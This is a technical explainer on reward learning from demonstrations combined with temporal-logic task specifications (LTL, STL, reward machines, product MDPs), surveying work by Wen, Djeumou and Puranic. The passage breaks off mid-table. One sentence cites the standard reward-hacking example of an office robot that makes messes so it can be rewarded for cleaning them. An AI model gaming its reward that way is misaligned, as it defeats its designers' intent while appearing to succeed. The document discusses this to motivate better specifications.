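# Combining formal task specifications with reward learning from demonstrations

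## Why do demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous, and what is a formal task specification?

Reward learning from demonstrations is a way to program a robot, or any other agent that acts step by step, through examples. A person performs the task a few times, and an algorithm uses the recordings to infer a reward function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. The robot then tries to maximise the total. This saves the designer from writing the reward function by hand, but many different reward functions fit the same recordings, and they can lead to quite different behaviour in situations the recordings don't cover.

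A formal task specification states what a task requires in a formal language with an exact meaning, so that a computer can check behaviour against it. Such specifications come from the field of program verification. Hybrid methods learn from both demonstrations and a specification, in the hope that the specification will rule out some of the rewards that fit the demonstrations.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

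Most work on the subject models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance of ending up in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function r(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and setting the discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

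Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) set out this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assuming that the behaviour is optimal. Kalman had already asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function, according to the history in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021).

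A robot can learn a reward function from demonstrations instead of copying the actions, because a copied policy is tied to the states in which someone demonstrated it. A reward function is usually more compact, and the robot can optimise it again on a new map.

Real demonstrators make mistakes, so strict optimality is an awkward assumption. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a probability for every possible trajectory ζ:

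P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z

R(ζ) is the total reward along the trajectory, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. This formula applies when actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, Ziebart's group uses an approximation that also multiplies by the transition probabilities. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps or left turns. The algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's expected feature counts match the demonstrated ones. Many distributions over trajectories would match these counts, and the maximum-entropy one adds no further preference among trajectories.

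Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. That was a fair result for 2008, but the held-out trips used the same road network as the training trips, so the test measured prediction in a familiar city and could not establish that the learned costs were the drivers' real ones. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches the method, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the same exponential formula.

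### Two rewards, two maps

For example, a delivery robot might move on a grid of road and gravel cells. Reward A gives +10 at the goal, −1 per step and −5 per gravel cell. Reward B is the same but without the gravel penalty.

In the training map, the shortest route to the goal is all road, say 5 steps long, and the demonstrator always takes it. Every other route is longer, so it scores lower under both A and B, and lower still under A if it touches gravel. The demonstrated route is therefore optimal under both rewards, so more demonstrations of it would not distinguish them.

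The new map offers a 4-step route across 2 gravel cells and a road route of 8 steps.

| Route | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Training map: 5 steps, all road | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| New map: 4 steps, 2 on gravel | 10 − 4 − 10 = −4 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| New map: 8 steps, all road | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 8 = 2 |

A robot with reward A goes round by road. A robot with reward B drives over the gravel. Neither has made a planning error.

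Maximum-entropy IRL can learn slightly more from the training map, because it also uses the routes the demonstrator passed up as evidence. Suppose the only alternative to the 5-step road route was 7 steps long with 1 gravel cell. Under reward B, the demonstrated route is 2 points better than the alternative, which gives it a probability of 88%. Under reward A, it is 7 points better, which raises the probability to 99.9%. After a few dozen demonstrations that all take the road route, A looks like the better explanation.

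But a reward C with +10 at the goal, −3.5 per step and no gravel penalty also puts the demonstrated route 7 points ahead, because the alternative is 2 steps longer. A and C assign the same probability to any set of demonstrations on that map, however large, so the data cannot show whether the demonstrator dislikes gravel or is in a great hurry. On the new map, C scores the gravel route at −4 and the road route at −18, so the robot crosses the gravel.

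The same ambiguity arises beyond toy maps. Ng and Russell called it degeneracy, and the extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is optimal. Cao and colleagues show that the reward stays undetermined even for an observer who knows the optimal policy perfectly, and there is now an exact theory of which rewards no demonstration can tell apart. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats IRL algorithms as different principles for selecting one reward from a set that fits equally well. Ng and Russell's heuristic, for instance, picks the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This convention may be sensible, but nothing in the demonstrations supports it over another.

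The ambiguity doesn't matter if the goal is to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour in the same environment, because any reward that fits the demonstrations will do. But predicting or reproducing that behaviour in a changed environment requires the demonstrator's actual reward, as Cao and colleagues stress. They borrow the point from economics, where Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when policy changes, so a model that fits past behaviour can fail under a new policy.

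### Propositions and linear temporal logic

The owner of the delivery robot may know that it has to keep off gravel. Temporal logic can express that rule precisely enough for an algorithm to use.

The basic unit is the proposition, a statement that is true or false at each moment. Two are enough for the delivery robot, *gravel* ("the robot is on gravel") and *goal* ("the robot is at the goal"). A labelling function takes a state and returns the set of propositions that are true in it, which is the empty set on a road cell, {gravel} on a gravel cell, and {goal} at the destination. On a real robot, the labelling function is a detector that uses camera images or a map, and it can be wrong. As the robot moves, it produces a sequence of these sets, and a formula is a test that the sequence passes or fails. Any aspect of the motion that no proposition describes, such as speed, doesn't affect the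 result.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from propositions with the ordinary connectives (not ¬, and ∧, or ∨, if–then ⇒) and four main temporal operators. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, define them over infinite sequences:

| Operator | Symbol | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| next | X p | p is true at the next position |
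| until | p U q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every position before that |
| eventually | F p | p is true now or at some later position |
| always | G p | p is true now and at every later position |

Only "next" and "until" are strictly necessary. "Eventually p" is short for "true until p", and "always p" for "not eventually not p". The operators are useful mostly because they nest. G F kitchen means the robot keeps returning to the kitchen forever, and G (request ⇒ F response) means a response follows every request.

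The meaning of "next" depends on when the sequence gets a new entry. Tumova and colleagues use the formula G (kitchen ⇒ X room) to send a robot to the meeting room straight after each kitchen visit. This works if the sequence gets a new entry only when the set of true propositions changes. If the robot records the true propositions at fixed intervals, the same formula requires it to be in the meeting room one interval after each entry recorded in the kitchen, which may be physically impossible.

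"Avoid gravel until the goal" becomes:

¬gravel U goal

This formula is false if the robot touches gravel on the way or stays on the road without ever arriving. Wen, Papusha and Topcu (2017), in *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information*, write the same kind of task as (¬obstacle U goal) ∧ F goal. Under the table's definition of "until", F goal is redundant because the first half already requires the robot to reach the goal. It matters only under a weaker "until" that some authors use, which also holds if the robot avoids obstacles forever without reaching the goal.

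A formula with an exact meaning can still require less than its writer intended. This one requires ¬gravel only at positions before the goal, so the goal cell itself may be gravel, and the robot may enter gravel after reaching the goal.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

LTL expresses the order of events well, but it has no direct way to state that the robot should keep half a metre from the gravel or arrive within thirty seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces propositions with inequalities over real-valued signals, such as "distance to gravel − 0.5 ≥ 0". It also attaches time windows to the operators, so F[0,30] means "at some point within 30 seconds".

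Because the basic statements are inequalities, an STL formula also yields a number, its robustness, which measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates the formula. The robustness of an inequality is its margin. "Not" flips the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. "Always" takes the minimum over the time window, and "eventually" takes the maximum. The trajectory satisfies the formula if the robustness is positive and violates it if the robustness is negative. According to *RTAMT* (2025), a paper on software for monitoring robustness, the idea goes back to Fainekos and Pappas, and Donzé and Maler adapted it to STL.

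*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) gives an example in which a signal s takes the values 11 and then 5, and the formula is "eventually s < 10". The margins are 10 − 11 = −1 and 10 − 5 = 5. For "eventually", the robustness is the larger margin, 5, so the trajectory satisfies the formula comfortably. If the formula were "always s < 10", the robustness would be the smaller margin, −1, and the trajectory would narrowly fail.

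Li and colleagues used robustness as the reward for reinforcement learning, but they defined their own logic because they objected that STL requires a time bound on every operator. A robot that has to put a beer in the fridge needs no deadline for opening the door, and a badly chosen deadline can make a feasible task impossible. The objection applies less to the current definition of STL in Tumova and colleagues, which allows an infinite time window.

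A deeper difficulty is that a reward in an MDP depends on the current step, while robustness is a minimum or maximum over a whole stretch of trajectory. If s was 11 a minute ago, the trajectory has already violated "always s < 10", even if s is 5 now. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, note that the usual fix, adding recent history to the state, becomes intractable for long tasks.

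They also avoid maximising average robustness, because a high average can hide frequent failure. Suppose one policy passes every run by a margin of 1, and another fails four runs out of five by a margin of 1 but passes the fifth by 20. The unreliable policy has the higher average, 3.2 compared with 1.

### Task automata and reward machines

A more compact form of memory is a task automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the propositions step by step and tracks progress through the task. Algorithms can translate any LTL formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying it. In general, the automaton must accept or reject infinite sequences, and its size can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, although Tumova and colleagues report that it is usually much smaller in practice.

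Co-safe formulas, which a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to prove satisfied, are simpler to handle. "Eventually reach the goal" is co-safe, but "always avoid gravel" is not, because no finite stretch can prove that the robot will never touch gravel. An ordinary finite automaton can decide a co-safe formula. Wen and colleagues use only co-safe formulas because demonstrations are also finite.

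The formula ¬gravel U goal is co-safe, and three states are enough for its automaton:

- **Travelling** is the start state. If *goal* is true, the automaton moves to Arrived. If *goal* is false and *gravel* is true, it moves to Failed. If both are false, it stays where it is.
- **Arrived** is the accepting state. The automaton stays there whatever comes next.
- **Failed** is a dead end. The automaton stays there too, even if the robot later reaches the goal.

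On the new map's road route, the automaton reads empty sets and stays in Travelling until it reads {goal} at the eighth step and moves to Arrived. On the short route, it reads {gravel} at the first gravel cell and moves to Failed. The robot still reaches its destination two or three steps later, but the automaton cannot leave Failed.

A reward machine is a task automaton that also outputs a reward on each transition. For the delivery robot, one could attach a reward of 1 to the move from Travelling to Arrived and 0 to every other transition. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) introduces the idea with a robot that has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in state u₀. If the robot steps on a decoration, the episode ends with no reward. If it reaches the coffee, the machine moves to u₁. From u₁, stepping on a decoration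 still ends the episode with no reward, and reaching the office ends it with a reward of 1.

The robot therefore receives a reward of 1 or 0 in the same office cell, depending on whether it has already collected the coffee. No reward function over locations alone can express that. If the situation includes the machine's state, the reward again depends only on the present, and ordinary learning algorithms apply to the combined model, the product MDP. Toro Icarte and colleagues define their labelling function on transitions (state, action, next state) rather than on states, so that a proposition can also describe an event. Ordinary rewards, such as reward A, are reward machines with a single state.

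For STL, Bozkurt and colleagues build reward machines that store clock readings in their memory to track time windows. A policy that earns the maximum total reward of 1 from such a machine satisfies the formula with probability 1. In their simulations, policies trained with these machines had higher satisfaction rates and robustness scores than policies trained directly on robustness.

### From program verification to robotics

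Pnueli (1977) introduced temporal logic to computing in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. The standard notion of correctness at the time applied to programs that take an input, compute and stop. An operating system is meant to keep running, and its users want every request to eventually get an answer. Pnueli used two operators from the logic of tense, F and G, to state such properties. Gabbay, Pnueli and colleagues (1980) added "until" in *On the temporal analysis of fairness* and proved that the resulting language was expressively complete.

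Pnueli also showed that, for a system with finitely many states, an algorithm can decide whether q always eventually follows p. In outline, the algorithm deletes every state where q is true, then searches the remaining states for an endless run that starts from a state where p is true. If there is none, the property holds. Model checking grew out of this kind of procedure, in which a program searches a finite model of a system for behaviour that violates a formula. The 1977 paper lists "Robot driving programs" among the systems the framework covers, though all its examples are about software.

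Roboticists reversed the search, looking for behaviour that satisfies the formula. In *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots*, Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2005) used model-checking tools to find a discrete plan that satisfied a temporal formula, then converted the plan into continuous motion guaranteed to satisfy it too. By 2009, in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, the same researchers were generating whole controllers from formulas in a fragment of LTL, for tasks such as search and rescue.

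LTL was attractive partly for the guarantee and partly for the tasks it could express. "Go from A to B without hitting anything" is easy to write as a geometric problem. Visiting rooms in a fixed order, recharging between rounds and reacting to requests are much harder to write that way, but each takes only a line or so of LTL. Hand-written rewards for such tasks also tend to have loopholes. Li and colleagues give the standard example of an office robot that is rewarded for each mess it cleans up and learns to make messes so it can clean them up.

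### How to do the task, and what must hold

Demonstrations show how a person does the task, including details that nobody would think to write down, such as which of two equally short roads to take, how wide to swing at a corner, and how much saving a minute matters. The demonstrations on the training map contain almost no information about gravel, because the demonstrator never had a reason to go near it.

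A specification fixes what must hold on every map, including maps that no demonstrator has visited, but it leaves most other things open. For example, the formula ¬gravel U goal accepts both the 8-step road route and an 80-step tour of the neighbourhood. Wen and colleagues describe the limits of both demonstrations and specifications. A policy that matches the demonstrations can still conflict with a requirement that they never made explicit, and learning from demonstrations alone gives no advance guarantee about regions they did not cover. A requirement such as "obey traffic lights and road signs while driving from A to B" may also not capture everything one wants from a driver.

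Reward A also lets the robot cross gravel to avoid a long enough detour, whereas the formula forbids gravel however long the detour is. Crossing the gravel on the new map scores −4 under reward A, so the robot would cross it if the road route took 15 steps and scored 10 − 15 = −5. A penalty is the better description if gravel merely slows the robot down, and demonstrations on a map where crossing gravel saves many steps could help to teach it. If gravel wrecks the wheels, the robot's owner would do better to write the formula.

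## How is a specification built into reward learning?

A formula applies to a whole trajectory, while a reward function scores each step, so a hybrid method has to connect the two. It can add the probability of satisfying the formula to its learning objective, require that probability to reach a minimum, or use the formula to score the demonstrations before learning from them.

### The product MDP

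The bonus and the minimum both depend on the probability that a policy satisfies the formula. To compute it, the learner needs a model that tracks the formula's progress as the robot moves. The product MDP does this by pairing each state of the world with each state of the task automaton. If the delivery robot's map has 100 cells and its automaton has the states Travelling, Arrived and Failed, the product has 300 states, such as (cell 12, Travelling). Its transition probabilities are:

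p̄((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if δ(q, L(s′)) = q′, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the labelling function and δ is the automaton's transition rule. Suppose the robot is on a road cell, the automaton is in the state Travelling, and driving east takes the robot onto gravel with probability 0.9. In the product, driving east then leads to (gravel cell, Failed) with probability 0.9 and to (gravel cell, Travelling) with probability 0. The product adds only a memory of what has happened and does not change how the robot moves.

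The learner replays each demonstration through the automaton and pairs each step with the automaton's state. For example, a recording of two road cells followed by the goal becomes (road, Travelling), (road, Travelling), (goal, Arrived). The demonstrator doesn't need to know about the automaton.

Most IRL algorithms assume that the demonstrator's next action depends only on the current state. The coffee task breaks this assumption, because a person may walk down the same corridor in one direction before collecting the coffee and in the other direction afterwards. These recordings look inconsistent in the original MDP, but the product contains a separate copy of the corridor for each stage of the task, and each copy has one sensible direction.

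### A bonus for satisfying the formula

The method of Wen, Papusha and Topcu in *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information* starts from maximum-likelihood IRL. The reward is a weighted sum of hand-designed features, with weights θ. For any choice of weights, the learner computes Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following its policy. The policy favours actions with higher values but sometimes takes worse ones:

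π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

The sum is over all available actions a′. Ordinary maximum-likelihood IRL searches for the weights that make the demonstrated actions most probable. Wen and colleagues do the same in the product MDP and add a term for the formula.

For that term they need y(s̄), the probability that the current policy satisfies the formula from product state s̄. It is 1 if the automaton has already accepted, and 0 if the robot can no longer reach an accepting state. Everywhere else, it is an average over what could happen next:

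y(s̄) = Σₐ π(a | s̄) Σ p̄(s̄′ | s̄, a) y(s̄′)

The second sum runs over the possible next states s̄′. This is a fixed-point equation, since y appears on both sides. For example, suppose the delivery robot is at a junction and its policy takes the road with probability 0.8 and the gravel with probability 0.2. From the road cell, it reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and slips back to the junction with probability 0.1. Then:

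y(junction) = 0.8 × y(road) + 0.2 × 0

y(road) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × y(junction)

An algorithm can start with both values at 0 and apply the equations repeatedly. The value for the junction rises to 0.72, then 0.778, and settles at 0.783. The value for the road cell settles at 0.978.

The learner then minimises:

J(θ) = −Σ log π(a | s̄) − μ Σ y(s̄)

The first sum runs over the demonstrated steps, and the second over all possible starting states. The parameter μ sets how much the formula counts relative to the demonstrations. Gradient descent adjusts the weights using an approximate gradient that ignores part of how the policy changes with the weights.

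The second sum includes starting states that no demonstrator used, so the formula also shapes the robot's behaviour there.

The experiment used a 10-by-10 grid. The robot had to visit two green cells in either order and finish at a yellow cell without touching a red one. All the demonstrations started from the same blue cell and succeeded, and none entered the upper right corner. There were five features:

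- whether the demonstrator had taken the same action in the same state
- the probability that the action would complete the task
- the probability that it would move the task on to a later stage
- a penalty for the probability of reaching a red cell
- a cost for each step.

The researchers compared three learners. One used only the demonstrations in the original MDP, with simpler versions of the second and third features, because it had no automaton to define stages. Another used the product MDP without the bonus. The last used both, with μ = 0.01. Wen (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning With High-Level Task Specifications*, a dissertation that reprints the experiment, gives the probability of satisfying the formula from each starting cell:

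| Learner | Worst starting cell | Average | Weight on the red-cell penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.0000000069 | 0.304 | −0.82 |
| With the product MDP | 0.430 | 0.954 | −0.01 |
| With the product MDP and the bonus | 0.962 | 0.999 | 8.19 |

The weights in the last column explain much of the result. The demonstrators avoided red cells, but the first feature, which rewards doing what they did, already accounted for their behaviour. A red-cell penalty was therefore unnecessary for the learner with only demonstrations, which even gave it the wrong sign. The product MDP let the learner distinguish the stages of the task and raised the average to 0.954, but left the penalty near zero. With the bonus, the penalty became almost as important as copying the demonstrator.

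When the researchers varied μ between 0.0001 and 0.1, the average probability of satisfying the formula changed a great deal, but the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations stayed between roughly 11.5 and 12.1. The demonstrations were therefore at most 1.8 times as probable under one learned reward as under another, which is very little evidence for preferring either. The formula determined which reward was learned from among those that explained the demonstrations about equally well.

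The comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage. The last learner trained on the same quantity that the researchers used to score it, so its higher score is expected. The product MDP also included better features, so the increase from 0.304 to 0.954 reflects both changes. A person had already supplied a feature for red cells, so the formula was only needed to set its weight. All the tests used the training grid, and a feature that marks demonstrated actions in particular cells would be meaningless on another map.

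In a further test, the researchers left the rule about red cells out of the formula and scored the result against the full task. Performance was only slightly worse overall, because the learner had learned from the demonstrations to avoid red cells to some extent, but it dropped significantly in some cells next to obstacles. Demonstrations can make up for a missing rule if the features can express it and it needs no extra memory. If the formula had omitted a stage of the task, the automaton would lack the state needed to track that stage, and changing the reward weights could not add that state.

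Wen also tested a version that replaces the weighted features with a small neural network, which computes the reward from the colours of the surrounding 3-by-3 block of cells, the automaton's state and the action. The specification supplies only the memory, and the objective has no bonus. The robot had to reach three objects in a fixed order without touching an obstacle. After training on 100 demonstrations from a single grid, it completed the task with probability close to 1 on grids with randomly rearranged objects. A network trained to copy the actions also had access to the automaton's state, but it did well on the training grid and poorly on the new ones. IRL without the automaton did badly on both.

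This is better evidence of transfer than the 2017 experiment, though the conditions were favourable. Wen generated the demonstrations from a reward that was defined on the same product states and depended on the same 3-by-3 blocks that the network received. With 5-by-5 blocks, the learner needed more demonstrations to generalise well. Removing the obstacle rule from the automaton also hurt performance, especially with few demonstrations. When nobody can supply an automaton, the learner described in *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) infers one by querying the demonstrator.

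### A minimum probability of success

A bonus for satisfying the formula sets no lower limit on the probability of satisfying it, so the learner will accept a lower probability if that makes the demonstrations much more probable. In *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) instead require the policy to satisfy the formula with probability at least λ.

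They also drop the assumption that the learner can see the whole state. A person driving the delivery robot remotely may have a map of the site, while the robot's camera shows only the neighbouring cells. They call this difference information asymmetry. They model the problem as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which each state produces an observation. The policy must choose actions based on its observations, and it can also have a limited number of memory states.

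The learner looks for a policy that maximises causal entropy, which is the discounted sum of the expected values of −log π(a | s). The policy must meet two conditions:

- its expected total for each reward feature matches the total in the demonstrations
- Pr(φ) ≥ λ, where φ is the formula.

Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy that matches the expert's feature totals earns the same return as the expert, whatever the weights are. The method then selects the matching policy with the highest entropy, as in maximum-entropy IRL. Causal entropy measures the randomness of each choice given the current state. Maximising it in a fully observed MDP with random outcomes gives a convex optimisation problem, whereas maximising the entropy of whole trajectories does not.

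Partial observation makes the problem non-convex again. If two corridors look the same, a policy without memory must choose each action with the same probability in both. The expected number of times it takes action a in state s is therefore the expected number of visits to s multiplied by the probability of choosing a given what s looks like. Both factors are unknown, so a linear program cannot include their product.

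The algorithm gets round this with a sequence of linear programs:

1. It starts with a policy that chooses actions at random, and computes how often the policy visits each state.
2. It replaces the product of unknowns with a linear approximation that is accurate near the current policy. It then solves the resulting linear program, allowing the policy to change only slightly.
3. It computes the new policy's true visit counts and checks whether the true objective has improved. If so, it keeps the policy and allows a larger change next time. Otherwise, it rejects the policy and allows a smaller one.
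4. When the allowed change becomes tiny, it compares the policy's feature totals with the expert's. If the policy collects too much of a feature, the algorithm lowers that feature's weight, and then returns to the linear programs with the new reward.

The algorithm builds the product of the POMDP and an automaton for the formula, then finds the states from which the formula is certain to hold. The probability of satisfying the formula is the probability of reaching one of these states. The algorithm computes this probability from a separate set of undiscounted visit counts, because discounting would give a late success less weight than an early one. The method accepts general LTL formulas, not only co-safe ones.

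Despite the inequality, the algorithm lets the policy fall short of the minimum and subtracts a penalty, because a linear program with an unreachable minimum would have no solution. In the 2021 experiments, the penalty was 10 times the shortfall. A policy that missed the minimum by 0.1 therefore lost one point, and could still be chosen if it gained more than one point elsewhere. The algorithm computes the true probability for each policy, so a user can check whether the final one meets the minimum, provided the model is right. The algorithm also finds only a local optimum.

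#### Maze, Avoid, Intercept and Evade

The Maze experiment had 14 states. The agent could see only the walls around its current cell, and it slipped with probability 0.1. It had to leave the maze quickly, and the formula required it to always avoid two bad cells with a probability of at least 0.9. Djeumou and colleagues used one expert with full information and another with partial observation, and trained learners with and without memory.

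Without the formula, the learner with no memory earned 57% less reward from the fully informed expert's demonstrations than from the other expert's. With 10 memory states, the drop was 18%. With the formula, there was almost no drop. The two experts earned similar rewards, 48.22 for the fully informed one and 47.83 for the other, but the learner did worse with the informed expert's demonstrations because that expert's behaviour depended on things the learner couldn't see.

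The researchers also compared their algorithm with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a classifier can't tell its behaviour from the expert's. They gave GAIL the advantage of full observation during training, but their algorithm still earned more reward in every version except the one with neither memory nor the formula.

The group's longer paper, *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2022), adds results from other grid tasks. In Avoid, the agent must stay out of sight of two guards who follow fixed routes that it doesn't know. The learner failed to learn this task without the formula. In Intercept, the agent must catch another player before that player leaves the grid. The formula made no difference in this task. The paper's explanation, that the reward features already encoded the requirement, is reasonable but incomplete, because the Maze features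 in the 2021 version also included a penalty for bad cells, and the formula still helped there.

The evidence from Evade, in which the agent must reach its destination before a faster player catches it, is harder to interpret. The paper reports higher and less variable reward with the formula, but then describes the result as similar to that in Intercept, where there was no gain.

The same paper tests the method on a simulated Warthog, a large wheeled off-road vehicle, with 10 demonstrations. It reports a 294% difference between learning with and without the formula. According to the main text, the learner without the formula did better, but according to the graph's caption, it did worse. The caption fits the rest of the paper, so the main text is probably wrong on this point. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the formula helped, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

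### Grading the demonstrations

Wen's and Djeumou's methods both assume that the demonstrations come from an expert. But real recordings vary in quality, and someone still learning the controls will produce some bad ones. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) uses STL to evaluate and rank the demonstrations, then builds a reward for reinforcement learning from the results.

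The delivery robot can illustrate the scoring. Suppose it must always stay at least 0.5 metres from gravel, and must come within 1 metre of the goal at some point in the first 30 seconds:

G (distance to gravel − 0.5 ≥ 0) ∧ F[0,30] (1 − distance to goal ≥ 0)

The robustness of the whole formula is the smaller of the two margins.

| Demonstration | Closest to gravel | Closest to goal | Margins | Robustness |
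|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 m | 0.2 m | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.2 m | 0.5 m | −0.3 and 0.5 | −0.3 |

Standard IRL would treat all three routes as equally good examples. The robustness scores rank the first one highest and mark the third as a failure, although it also reached the goal. The third route's score is a minimum reached at a particular moment, when the robot was 0.2 metres from the gravel, so a reward can put the penalty there. The simplest reward would give every place on a route that route's score, but this would also penalise the good stretches of the third route.

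The scores also depend on the choice of units. If one requirement concerns distance in metres and another speed in kilometres per hour, taking the smaller margin compares unlike quantities. Someone has to rescale them, and the choice of scale can change the ranking.

Puranic and colleagues' 2020 method uses rewards that can depend on the history of the task, such as whether one step came before another. They tested it in small discrete worlds and in OpenAI Gym, a set of standard simulated control tasks, and reported better performance than maximum-causal-entropy IRL. Only their method had the STL formulas, so the comparison shows the combined value of that extra information and the ranking.

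Their later version, *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023), puts the formulas for a task with several subgoals into a graph and derives a single performance measure from it. *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (2022) addresses how to learn such a graph from demonstrations. The 2023 method uses its measure to score both the demonstrations and the learner's own behaviour. A reward inferred from mediocre demonstrations usually leads to mediocre behaviour, but a learner that can score its own attempts can detect when they are better than the demonstrations. The researchers report that, in simulations of several robot arms, the method needed far fewer demonstrations than earlier ones.

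### Requirements and guarantees

| | Wen and colleagues | Djeumou and colleagues | Puranic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the specification | Bonus | Constraint with a penalty for falling short | Ranking |
| Language | Co-safe LTL | LTL | STL |
| Model of the world | Known transition probabilities | Known transition and observation probabilities | A simulator or real trials |
| Other inputs | Features, labels and μ | Features, labels and λ | Measured signals for the formulas |
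| Guarantee | Exact probability of success in the model, but no minimum | Exact probability in the model, to compare with λ | None for the learned policy |

The first two methods can compute a probability of success because they use a model of how the world responds to each action. Having such a model is realistic for a small grid, but much less so for a robot arm handling soft objects. Djeumou and colleagues report handling POMDPs with tens of thousands of states, compared with tens for earlier IRL methods for partial observation, but someone still has to supply the transition probabilities. The ranking method doesn't need them, but it can't guarantee how well a policy learned from a high-scoring demonstration will perform.

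The methods also behave differently on a new map. In the 2017 method, the formula influences the reward weights during training, but nothing enforces it if the robot then plans on the new map with the learned reward alone. In Djeumou's method, the formula is a condition on planning, so the robot can apply it again whenever it computes a new policy, as long as it has a model of the new map and can label that map correctly. The experiments on Maze and the other grids did not test this.

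The formula can also guide a policy that has no explicit reward function. Innes and Ramamoorthy, in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, turn an LTL formula into a training loss for robot motions. Aloor, Patrikar and colleagues (2022), in *Follow The Rules*, apply the formula while the system is running, without changing the trained policy.

Their example is a small aircraft at an airfield without a control tower. Pilots there are supposed to fly a rectangular pattern before landing, but each does it a little differently. The researchers trained an imitation policy on flight paths from 111 days of transponder data for an airfield near Pittsburgh. They wrote the landing pattern as an STL formula that requires the aircraft to pass through three regions in order and stay in the last.

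At each decision, the system simulates possible continuations in a search tree. An action scores higher if the policy gives it a high probability and past flights often passed that way. It also scores higher if it has led to high STL robustness in the simulations, or if it has rarely been tried. The researchers report that the system performed 60% better in a simulator than imitation without the formula. The operator can change the rule without retraining the policy. But robustness is only one term in the score, so the aircraft can still break the rule if the other terms outweigh it.

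In newer work on LTL tasks, demonstrations sometimes serve only to guide exploration. The formula defines the entire reward, which the robot receives only when the automaton reaches an accepting state. On a long task, a robot that explores at random may never reach one, so demonstrations give it a route to start from. This avoids inferring a reward from behaviour, but it also discards any information in the demonstrations about preferences that the formula leaves out.

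## How much of the ambiguity does a specification remove?

A formula can rule out a reward function only if a robot maximising that reward would break the formula somewhere. Many different rewards can fit the same demonstrations and never cause a violation. Theorists have worked out which rewards fit the same behaviour, and their results show fairly precisely what a formula can add.

### Which rewards fit the same behaviour

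One way to change a reward without changing the behaviour it produces is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with 0 wherever the task ends, and change the reward to:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. Over a whole trip, these gains and losses cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state. The robot doesn't choose where it starts, so the ranking of its policies stays the same.

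For example, suppose γ is 1, every gravel cell has a potential of 3, and every other cell has a potential of 0. Driving onto gravel now earns 3 extra points and driving off it loses 3. Every route to the goal has the same total as before, although someone reading this reward function might think the demonstrator enjoys gravel.

Cao and colleagues proved that shaping accounts for all the ambiguity in one important case. The reward depends only on the state and action, and the demonstrator favours better actions but sometimes takes worse ones, as in maximum-causal-entropy IRL. For any function v, exactly one reward produces the observed policy π and gives each state the value v(s):

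r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here λ sets how random the demonstrator's choices are. On a map with 100 cells and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the 4 probabilities in each cell must add up to one. That leaves 100 free numbers, one for each cell.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended the theory to rewards that also depend on the next state. This adds another kind of ambiguity, which they call S′-redistribution. If an action can lead to several states, one can raise the reward for landing in one of them and lower it for another, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. They group rewards into invariance classes, each containing all the rewards that would produce the same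 data:

| What the observer has | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
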